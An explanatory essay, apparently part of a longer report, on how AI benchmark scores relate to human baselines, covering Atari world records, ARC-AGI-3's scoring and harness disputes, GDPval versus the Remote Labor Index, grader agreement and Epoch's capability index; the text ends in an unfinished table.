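Toromanoff and colleagues objected to calling agents "superhuman" for beating the usual human baseline. They collected human world records for 58 games and used those as the 100% mark instead. When scored against the usual baseline, the records have a median of 4,400% and a mean of 99,300%.

This lowered the median score of Rainbow, a leading agent that combined six improvements to DQN, from about 200% to 4.2%, and its mean from about 800% to 24%. Rainbow beat the record on two games.

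Toromanoff and colleagues then retested Rainbow under stricter rules. The emulator sometimes repeated the agent's previous action, so that memorising a fixed sequence of moves wouldn't work. The agent also had to choose from all 18 possible actions, including those with no effect in a given game, and training no longer treated each lost life as the end of a game. Rainbow's median score dropped to 2.6%, and it beat the record in one game.

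Removing the time limit on agents did little to close their gap with the record holders. Agents usually had 30 minutes per game, while the record holders had played for hours. The median for Rainbow-IQN, the researchers' own improved agent, was 2.8% with 30 minutes and 3.1% without a limit.

Some low scores had a simpler cause, which was that researchers often counted any gain in points as at most 1 to keep training stable. In Bowling, a large reward for a series of strikes therefore counted no more than a single pin, so the agent learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one at a time.

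A median of 3.1% doesn't mean that the agent has 3% of a champion's skill. In Atlantis, for example, agents never die and their score grows roughly in proportion to the time allowed, so a score six times as high may only mean that the agent played six times as long. The records also come from many people, each of whom may be exceptional at a single game. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) recommends using these records to test claims of superhuman play and extends the list to all 57 games. Badia and colleagues treat the usual human score only as a standard of "reasonable performance" and acknowledge that people can do better.

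### The interquartile mean and performance profiles

Training an agent on dozens of games takes a lot of computation, so researchers often do it only a few times, and one agent can look better than another by chance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) criticised papers for comparing means and medians without reporting the uncertainty that comes from so few runs. It recommended using the interquartile mean, performance profiles and interval estimates.

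The interquartile mean pools the scores from all games and training runs, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest, as *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) explains. A few enormous scores can't dominate it, and it uses much more of the data than the median does.

It would not have exposed MuZero's failures, however. Badia and colleagues give only one average per game, so the measure can only be approximated, by dropping each system's 14 lowest and 14 highest games and averaging the remaining 29. MuZero then scores about 2,970% and Agent57 about 2,140%. All six of MuZero's failures are among its 14 lowest games, so they are left out of its average.

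A performance profile does show them. It plots the share of scores above each possible threshold, which for these two agents gives the following counts:

| Threshold | MuZero: games above it | Agent57: games above it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 57 |
| 200% | 44 | 50 |
| 1,000% | 35 | 34 |
| 5,000% | 21 | 14 |

Agent57 does better at low thresholds and MuZero at high ones, so the choice of average matters much more than it would if one agent were ahead at every threshold.

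Researchers can calculate the intervals with a stratified bootstrap. For each game, a computer draws at random from the existing training runs, allowing repeats, until it has as many runs as the original set. It then recalculates the summary score and repeats the process thousands of times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. It accounts for luck in the agent's training but not for error in the human baseline, so the percentage of human level can be misleading even when the interval is narrow.

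### General-purpose models on new games

The agents described so far practised every game before the test. Recent studies instead test general-purpose models that take in images and text. *AtariBench* (2026) tested nine such models on 20 Atari games, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had the best average ranks. A trained specialist agent came first on 14 of the 16 games for which one was available.

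*AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people on 100 games adapted from popular titles on Apple's App Store and the gaming platform Steam. A language model wrote simplified versions, and the researchers played them and asked for corrections. The researchers keep 90% of the games private to keep them out of models' training data.

The human baseline came from 106 people recruited online. Each person played ten randomly chosen games once, for two minutes per game, so about 11 people played each game. Seven models also got two minutes of game time, but the game paused every second while they chose their next moves, so overall they took 12 to 18 times as long as people.

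Ying and colleagues express each model's score on a game as a percentage of the median human score, without correcting for random play. They limit each result to between 1% and 10,000% and take the geometric mean over all the games. The best model got 8.5%, and the differences between the top six models were not statistically significant.

Few of the scores on individual games were close to that average. On 30–40% of the games, the models scored less than 1% of the human median, and on most of the others they scored 10–30%. They beat the median person on a handful of easy games. The models did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based games, so slow reactions don't seem to explain the gap. They had the most trouble with games that require memory, planning or working out unfamiliar rules.

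The 8.5% also depends on the lower limit, as Fourati's geometric mean did. If the scores below 1% were zero, a limit of 0.1% would reduce the 8.5% to about 4%. The strongest models in the test, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, were several releases old by late 2026, so newer ones may do better.

Other suites use far fewer people. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, gives results from GameWorld, a suite of 170 tasks in 34 games. GameWorld's human references are one novice and one expert, and all 18 combinations of model and interface scored below both. The higher of the novice's two scores was 64.1, and the expert's was 82.6.

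*Game2Player* (2026) used a larger human sample for its own test, PlayerBench. Fifteen people played the games for the first time, in real time and with the same instructions as the models. The strongest commercial models made about 60% of the possible progress on the tasks, which is not the same as 60% of the human score.

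## ARC-AGI-3: one model, two scores on the same day

On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that makes AI benchmarks, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same set of games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software around a model during a test. These two differed in how much the model could remember from one move to the next.

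### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, consists of 135 small puzzle games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, which object the player controls or how to win. The first level of each game is easy and works as a tutorial, and later levels combine the rules the player has learned. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help.

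*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper introducing the benchmark, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The score therefore depends on how many actions a player needs to finish a game it has never seen. The designers kept words, numbers and recognisable objects out of the games so that general knowledge wouldn't help much.

Anyone can play 25 of the games. The foundation uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models, and keeps the last 55 for a competition. It made the private games considerably harder than the public ones.

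### Scoring one level

The paper gives this formula for a level:

level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

Here a is the number of actions the model took and h is the human reference. The foundation sets h to the median number of actions among the people who completed the level, or to the higher of the two middle counts if the number of people is even. Thinking doesn't count as an action, however long it takes.

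Suppose ten people try a level and five complete it, in 14, 18, 20, 31 and 45 actions. The reference is 20.

| Model's actions | Human actions / model's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2, above the cap | 115% |
| 20 | 1 | 100% |
| 25 | 0.8 | 64% |
| 40 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 80 | 0.25 | 6% |
| Still not finished after 100 | none | 0% |

The paper's text sets the maximum score at 115%, but the printed formula applies the cap before squaring, so it would give 132% in the top row. The bottom row is there because the foundation stops a model after five times the human number of actions to save money. The paper gives the example of a model that needs 100 actions where people need 10 and scores 1%. Because of the cutoff, that model would score zero on the official leaderboard.

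Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the last and add up to 15. The game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so a model that finishes only the first three levels gets at most 6/15, or 40%, however well it plays them. The final score is the average over all games.

Squaring is meant to penalise trial and error, but it makes the total hard to interpret. A score of 62.7% could mean that a model finished every level with about 26% more actions than the human reference, or that it matched people on some levels and never finished others. ARC Prize reports that the best models are closer to the second pattern, usually playing about as efficiently as people once they have worked out a game's rules.

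### What "humans score 100%" means

According to ARC Prize, humans can solve 100% of the games. At least two people completed each game on their first try, but this doesn't mean that every person can complete every game or that an average player would score 100%.

In the example above, the two fastest people would each score 115% on the level, the third 100%, and the other two 42% and 20%. The human reference leaves out everyone who failed, such as the five who gave up here. They would score zero, which would make the average of all ten 39%.

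The ARC Prize Foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco on 414 candidate games, with about ten people per game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, however, puts the number of participants at 458. The foundation paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. It sent games that fewer than two people completed back to the designers. In 342 attempts at the 25 public games, people succeeded 145 times, or 42%. All ten people who tried one of these games completed it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did.

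OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's game records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI benefits from a low human score, but the records are public, so others can check the calculation. The estimate is also plausible because 42% of attempts succeeded and people who got stuck halfway received partial credit. No such figure exists for the private games, because ARC Prize publishes results for individual games only from the public set (Stanford AIMS Lab, *Agents & Tool Use*).

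*momom2's Shortform*, a forum post, calls the contrast between 100% for humans and less than 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation chose its measure to get the result it wanted. That is too harsh, because the foundation states its selection rule openly, and a benchmark meant to find things people can do and AI can't has to exclude games people can't beat. But the objection to the headline comparison is fair. ARC Prize adds to the confusion by writing that Astra used fewer actions than "the median tested human" on 96% of levels, when the comparison was with the median person who completed each level, which is a higher standard.

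ARC-AGI-2, the previous version, shows the difference more clearly. It consists of static puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports tests of 407 people in 515 sessions under similar conditions. Each puzzle was solved by at least two people, but the average score was 60%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Astra's 95% on ARC-AGI-2 is therefore slightly below the panel's combined 100%, but more than one and a half times the average person's score.

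### From 0.5% to 30% in four months

At launch, every leading model scored below 1%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was best at 0.37%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was third at 0.25%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The human reference was then the second-best of the ten players. In April the foundation changed it to the median among players who completed the level, because one lucky run could make the standard unreasonably strict. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%.

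In the April version of the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, Opus 4.6 leads with 0.50% and Gemini has 0.40%. The new rules can't fully explain the changes in scores, because they can only raise a score and GPT-5.4 fell from 0.26% to 0.20%. The foundation must also have changed the runs or the rounding. At this level a model has completed almost nothing, so the order of the models means very little.

In July Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, nearly four times the previous record of 7.8%, set by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize attributed the increase to better reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that training on similar games could also explain it, since Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the benchmark's format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and did worse than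 Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way.

There is no proof that Anthropic did this, but the foundation had already suspected something similar with its older puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 had used ARC's code for colours, in which 3 stands for green, although the instructions didn't mention the code or the name ARC. Practice on similar games would weaken the comparison with people, because the human testers hadn't practised.

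### What the second harness changes

In July OpenAI attributed Sol's low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol still had access to its past moves and the short notes in its replies, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

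OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. With both on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output as before.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but OpenAI tested Sol on the public games, while official scores, including Opus 5's, come from the harder semi-private set. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, so OpenAI's result doesn't show that Sol was better than Opus 5.

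François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepted OpenAI's main point. He objects to harnesses made for the benchmark but considers general settings fair if every customer can use them. He said that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but that he can accept this if testers report the settings and the cost.

By September ARC Prize had two official conditions. With the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness keeps its private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize ran Astra with both, at six levels of reasoning effort (costs are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars):

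| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

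The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning effort did. With effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, 34 percentage points higher than its best result on the Standard harness, and the run cost less. On the Standard harness, Astra scored higher with effort set to "none" than to "low". Perhaps a model without private reasoning writes more of its thinking into its visible notes, which that harness keeps, but ARC Prize doesn't discuss the reason.

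### 99.9% next to 7.8%

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, states that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Its results table puts this next to 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5. A footnote discloses that Astra used OpenAI's own settings, but not that Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness. TNW points out the mismatch in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* and admits that its own launch report had repeated it. On the Standard harness, the score still rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, a very large increase for two models from the same company.

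ARC Prize prefers the Standard score for comparing models because every company's model gets the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter score measures how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it. ARC Prize now reports both.

OpenAI's word "saturates" is accurate for the Provider Adapter, where all six scores are between 96.7% and 99.9% and a better model could hardly score higher. It isn't accurate for the Standard harness, where Astra was more than 37 points short of the maximum.

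ARC Prize agrees that Astra has matched people on this benchmark. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human reference on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. But ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of what people do, and ARC Prize said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

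### Comparing people with a model that forgets

The human testers remembered their reasoning from one move to the next. A person tested under the equivalent of the Standard harness would forget it after every move and have to rely on notes. People would probably do much worse that way, though ARC Prize didn't test this. The Provider Adapter therefore seems closer to the human conditions, and I would give its 99.9% more weight when comparing the model with people.

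The match isn't exact. The testers had no scratch pad, while even the Standard harness lets a model keep written notes. People also saw a coloured picture, while the models in OpenAI's experiments received each frame as text. The stricter Standard harness is a reasonable test of AI models, because deciding what to write down is a useful skill and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games this way. But the 62.7% still compares people who kept their memories with a model that lost part of its own.

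Other harnesses give a model tools that the human testers did not have. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra built separate programs for finding routes, fighting and predicting patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

The foundation originally rejected harnesses because it believed that their benefits didn't carry over to new games. Its main example in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper is a harness from Duke University, which raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, TR87, but left it at 0% on another, BP35. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had built their harnesses around three other games, so TR87 was apparently new too. A smaller share of people also completed BP35 (two of 14) than TR87 (six of 12).

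Since Astra's release, companies have reported near-perfect scores for older models too. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Opus 5 with basic tools for searching files and running code. The result is the vendor's own, presumably from the public games, since outsiders can't run the private ones. A perfect score on the public games proves little, because the foundation has released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves.

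### Efficient in moves, expensive in computation

The benchmark measures efficiency only by the number of actions taken. A model can consider thousands of possible moves before choosing one, and this counts as one action. The foundation calls this choice "opinionated" and made it so that people and machines could be measured in the same unit.

People were still much cheaper than Astra. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 per attempted game, before bonuses. If people complete 42% of their attempts, as they did on the public games, each completed game costs about $35 including the $5 bonus, roughly a tenth of Astra's cost. Testers earned the bonus for completing a game regardless of how many actions they took, so they had no financial reason to save actions. People paid to use as few actions as possible might set a stricter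 human baseline.

AI systems score much lower when their computation is limited. In the ARC Prize competition on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, programs must play hidden games within nine hours and without internet access, so they can't call a commercial model like Astra. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) reports an official score of 16.53% under these conditions.

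## Tests built from paid work: high scores on GDPval, low scores on the Remote Labor Index

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched or beat human professionals in 71% of comparisons on GDPval, but in only about 2% on the Remote Labor Index (RLI). GDPval is OpenAI's own benchmark and consists mostly of office tasks such as reports and spreadsheets. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built the RLI from freelance projects such as animations and 3D models. Both benchmarks cover paid work and use a professional's finished work as the human baseline.

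### GDPval: office tasks and blind comparisons

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) selected 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. GPT-4o labelled the tasks in a US government database of occupations as digital or not, and an occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of it.

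Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, the finished product that the professional made. In one task, a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to combine two field reports into a report on an insurance claim. The average task takes a professional seven hours according to the paper's text, or nearly nine according to its table. The median is four hours.

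The published scores come from 220 of these tasks. Graders who work in the task's occupation see the request, the files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, and rank the deliverables. Each comparison takes over an hour. At launch, three graders judged each of a model's three attempts at a task, so a model's score could draw on 1,980 comparisons. The graders could sometimes guess which deliverable came from a model. For example, Grok's deliverables occasionally included its name, and those from OpenAI's models often contained em dashes.

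### Parity is at 50%, or higher with ties

The "win or tie" percentage is the share of comparisons in which the grader preferred the model's work or considered the two equally good. If graders always picked a winner, two equally skilled experts would each win half the time. So a score of 50% means parity with the expert, and 100% means graders never preferred the expert's work.

Ties raise the parity mark. If two equally good experts tie in a share t of comparisons, each has a win-or-tie rate of

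parity = (1 − t)/2 + t = (1 + t)/2

If two equally matched experts tie in 20% of comparisons, each wins 40% outright and has a win-or-tie rate of 60%. Counting a tie as half a win, as in chess, keeps parity at 50%.

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, gives wins and ties separately for the two best official results as of February 2026. The last three rows of this table follow from its figures.

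| Result on GDPval | GPT-5.2 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wins | 60% | 50% |
| Ties | 14% | 21% |
| Win or tie | 74% | 71% |
| Losses | 26% | 29% |
| Score with ties as half a win | 67% | 60.5% |
| Win-or-tie rate that would mean parity | 57% | 60.5% |

Both models are above parity whether or not ties count as successes. GPT-5.2 Pro leads by three points if ties count and by ten if only wins count.

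When GDPval launched in September 2025, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with human experts. The experts won more than half, so the model was below parity no matter how many of its results were ties. It was still much closer to the expert standard than "47.6% of human level" would suggest. GPT-4o, then about 15 months old, scored 13.7%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*.

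Newer models don't always do better on these tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, uses an adapted version of GDPval that compares models with one another instead of with people. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below GPT-5.6 Sol, so graders would be expected to prefer Astra's work about 44% of the time.

### The Remote Labor Index: work a client would accept

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* (RLI) from 240 projects. They bought finished projects from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, for an average of $41 each, and added some from other sources. Each project includes the brief, the input files and the freelancer's deliverable. The original work took 28.9 hours and cost $633 on average, but a few large projects raise these figures. The medians are 11.5 hours and $200. One of the longest public examples, which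 took 60 hours, is a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations of their features.

Three graders compare each AI deliverable with the freelancer's, and the majority decides whether the AI's passes. To pass, it must satisfy the brief at least as well as the freelancer's, and a "reasonable client" would have to accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

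The best agent at launch, Manus, passed six of the 240 projects (2.5%), and GPT-5 passed four. Weighting the projects by price would have lowered Manus's score to 1.2%, because the six it completed were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total.

The newest results, in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, are 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* and Import AI (2026), a newsletter, report 16.1% for Fable 5, presumably the figure before a small correction. The difference is well within the margin of error, which is nearly five points at this level for a sample of 240 projects. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the public leaderboard, has no scores for later models such as GPT-6 Astra.

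Better test conditions probably account for part of the increase. According to Brand and Burnham, agents in the first tests had one hour per project and little relevant software. The Center for AI Safety now gives them up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticises the work before submission. The spending limit has risen from $30 per project to $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5. The $150 limit is three quarters of the median freelancer's fee.

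An automation rate of 15.8% doesn't mean 15.8% of human level either. Mazeika and colleagues didn't have a second group of freelancers do the same projects, and some of that group's work would probably have failed the comparison with the original. If the second group had passed on 70% of the projects, Fable 5's rate would be 23% of theirs.

### Why GPT-5.2 scores 71% and 2%

Several models have taken both tests, and the results for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 show how far apart the scores are:

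| Model | GDPval | RLI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71% | 2.1% or 2.5%, depending on the setting |

The comparison is imperfect because Patwardhan and colleagues count only wins in GPT-5's 39%, and GPT-5.2 ran at a higher reasoning setting on GDPval than on the RLI. But these differences are far too small to explain the gap.

The types of files probably explain much of the difference. GDPval tasks mostly call for text or Microsoft Office files, which language models handle well. Brand and Burnham point out that the RLI includes only projects whose results graders can judge by looking or listening, so it has a lot of design, video and audio. Mazeika and colleagues judged 46% of the AI deliverables to be of poor quality and 36% to be incomplete. One typical failure was an 8-second video where the client wanted 8 minutes. The few successes were mainly in audio editing,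 image generation, report writing and data visualisation.

The agents also lacked some of the freelancers' tools. Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on the Linux computers in the test, so agents had to use less capable alternatives.

RLI projects take people about four times as long as GDPval tasks on average, but length explains less of the gap in scores than one might expect. On GDPval, models do best on tasks that take people up to two hours, and they do worse as tasks get longer. On the RLI, the Center for AI Safety found that models were no less successful on projects that had taken the freelancer longer. Current models can finish in minutes some coding projects that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

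The two benchmarks' thresholds for success are more similar than they look, because both count work that is usable but clearly worse than the professional's as a failure. For GDPval, OpenAI had other experts examine the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the professional's work. These experts rated about 29% of the deliverables unfit for use, including 3% that could do serious harm, such as a wrong diagnosis. They rated about half acceptable but weaker than the professional's work, and the rest better than it. If only unfit work had counted as a failure, GPT-5's score would have been about 82%, not 39%.

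Unlike GDPval's graders, RLI's graders know which deliverable is the freelancer's. This may make them stricter with the AI's work and lower its scores, though an 8-second video would fail even if they didn't know.

Both benchmarks give unusually complete instructions, which probably makes both scores higher than they would be at work but doesn't explain much of the gap between them. *GDPVAL* (2025), a blog post on the benchmark, reprints an audit task that specifies the confidence level, the tolerable error rate, the columns to compare and even the name of the new spreadsheet tab. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's prompts to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

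The choice of tasks also matters within office work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues argue against choosing fields by their share of GDP, as GDPval does, because AI's impact is concentrated in a few fields. Their benchmark, GDPx, covers eleven fields where they expect AI to be most valuable, including chip design, finance and law. When GDPx launched in November 2026, the best model scored 12% (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, *GDPx*, 2026). In one finance task, a model has to search about 2,000 files for the facts relevant to a company takeover, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. GDPval includes both fields, so models can score high on short, fully specified tasks in them and still fail at longer ones where they have to find the information themselves.

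### Ten steps at 90% each

Most paid projects have several steps, and an error in any one of them can make the result useless. If a system succeeds at each of ten steps 90% of the time, its chance of completing all ten is

0.9¹⁰ = 0.35, or 35%

To complete 90% of such projects, it would need a success rate of about 99% on every step.

This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that success or failure at one step doesn't change the chances at the others. In real projects, they often aren't. Suppose a system gets every step right in 90% of projects and every step wrong in the rest, perhaps because it can't open the client's files. Its success rate per step is still 90%, but it completes 90% of the projects. If it instead makes exactly one error in every project, its success rate per step is again 90%, but it completes none.

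Errors can also cause further errors. If an agent misreads a measurement on a floor plan, every picture of the finished room will be wrong. But a system that finds and fixes half its errors before moving on raises its success rate per step from 90% to 95%, and its chance of completing all ten steps from 35% to 60%.

An RLI project takes about four times as long as a GDPval task, so we can test whether this arithmetic explains the gap between the benchmarks by treating each project as a chain of four tasks. GPT-5's 39% on GDPval would become 0.39⁴, or 2.3%, close to its actual 1.7% on the RLI. But GPT-5.2's 71% would become 25%, about ten times its actual score. The match for GPT-5 therefore looks like a coincidence, and RLI projects must be harder in ways other than length.

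### Disagreement between graders

On GDPval, two human experts agree about 71% of the time. If one expert chooses a tie and the other picks a winner, that counts as half an agreement. Two people who picked winners by tossing a coin would agree 50% of the time, so the experts' judgements contain a lot of noise or personal taste.

Averaging many comparisons makes the score more stable, but random errors still pull it toward 50%. Suppose a model's work is better on 90% of tasks and each grader picks the wrong deliverable 18% of the time, an error rate that would produce about the observed level of agreement. The measured win rate would be 76%. Likewise, a model far behind the experts would appear closer to parity than it is.

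The RLI's agreement rate is much higher, at 94.4%, but high agreement was easy to reach at launch because nearly all the work failed. Two graders who each accepted 3% of deliverables at random would agree 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work becomes more complex, and suggest countering this with more experienced graders and more time. At launch, RLI graders spent an average of 11 minutes on each evaluation, far less than GDPval's graders, though obvious failures such as empty files take little time to reject.

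Automated graders are cheaper but less reliable. OpenAI's grader for GDPval, which uses GPT-5, agrees with human experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less often than the experts agree with one another. But it agrees with them less often when grading OpenAI's strongest models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models often prefer their own answers, and recommend human graders for the main results.

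The Center for AI Safety found a larger error with its own automated judge. It adjusted the judge until the overall pass rate for four earlier models matched the human graders' 3.3%, then used it on newer ones:

| Model | Human graders | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but gave the newest ones success rates two to three times their actual rates. One reason is that an AI judge has the same weaknesses as the AI it grades. For a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator along with a crude 3D model that didn't match it. To notice the problem, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file, which current agents can't do reliably.

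### Who runs the benchmarks

OpenAI sells the kind of system that GDPval tests, so it benefits from high scores. It also used its own models to screen the tasks. It did publish a result in which a competitor's model came first, and anyone can inspect the 220 public tasks. But developers can also train on those tasks, whereas 230 of the RLI's 240 projects are private.

The Center for AI Safety has no commercial model to promote, but it isn't neutral, because it campaigns on the risks of AI. It cites the RLI in *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*, which presents a tool for estimating the wages people lose to AI. Low RLI scores support the view that AI can't yet replace most freelancers, though a rapid rise would support the view that it soon will. Outsiders can use the RLI's open-source grading platform, but they can't check the results on the private projects.

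### From tasks to jobs

A worker who delegates a task to AI still has to check the result and sometimes redo the work. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate the expected time as

time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's working time, R is the time to review its work, H is the time a person needs for the task, and w is the share of the model's deliverables that are good enough. An average task took an expert 404 minutes, and a review took 109. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes, which makes it 90 times as fast as the expert. But with w at 39%, the expected total is 360 minutes, so the expert finishes only 1.12 times as fast as without AI.

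If 74% of the deliverables were good enough, the expert would be about 1.85 times as fast by the same formula. A perfect model would raise this to only 3.6 times if the expert still spent 109 minutes checking each result. The calculation leaves out the possibility that reviews get faster with practice, the time needed to check people's own work, and rare, disastrous mistakes.

The effect on a whole job is smaller because such tasks are only part of it. If they take up 60% of someone's time and AI makes that part 1.85 times as fast, the whole job takes about 28% less time. The remaining work includes tasks neither benchmark covers, such as talking to clients, working in a team and finding out what needs doing. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even AI with near-perfect scores on these benchmarks would change jobs rather than eliminate them. People would do less of the work themselves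 and spend more time planning, delegating and checking.

AI can affect workers even when the automation rate is low. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), a blog post, describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, who studied nearly 2.3 million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand in the categories most exposed to language models fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared. Freelancers' profiles, education and ratings became less useful for predicting who got hired, while their hourly rates became more useful. During that period, no AI agent scored above 4.2% on the RLI. Clients don't need an agent that can finish a project alone, because they may use AI for parts of the project or hire someone cheaper who uses it.

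AI can also create work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related freelance projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Both companies have an interest in that result, and growth in AI-related projects doesn't show what happened to the freelancers who lost other work. Still, the finding is a reason not to interpret an automation rate of 15.8% as a forecast that 15.8% of freelance jobs will disappear.

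## Aggregates that give no percentage: capability indices and task time horizons

Several widely quoted measures of AI progress don't give a percentage of human level. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts GPT-5 at 150 on a scale with no maximum. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is scored out of 100, but a score of 100 would mean the top result on a set of tests, regardless of how people score on them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports lengths of time, such as 4 hours and 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. These times are based on timing people, but they don't measure how close a model is to human level. All three measures are mainly tools for comparing AI models with one another.

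### Comparing models that took different tests

Two models may have no recent benchmark in common, because companies stop reporting the ones that are saturated. Epoch AI gets around this with item response theory, which, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, comes from educational testing and makes it possible to compare students who sat different exams. The Rasch model that Truong and colleagues used to find faulty questions is a simple version of it. Epoch AI applies the idea to whole benchmarks and adds a slope:

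expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which becomes its ECI score, and D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope α determines how quickly scores rise as models become more capable. Psychologists call it "discrimination" because it determines how sharply a test separates people of similar ability. The term comes up in a discussion of *A benchmark is a sensor*.

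Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, and ARC-AGI, the first set of ARC's visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ. The first row of this table applies the formula to a weaker model.

| Model's ECI score | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
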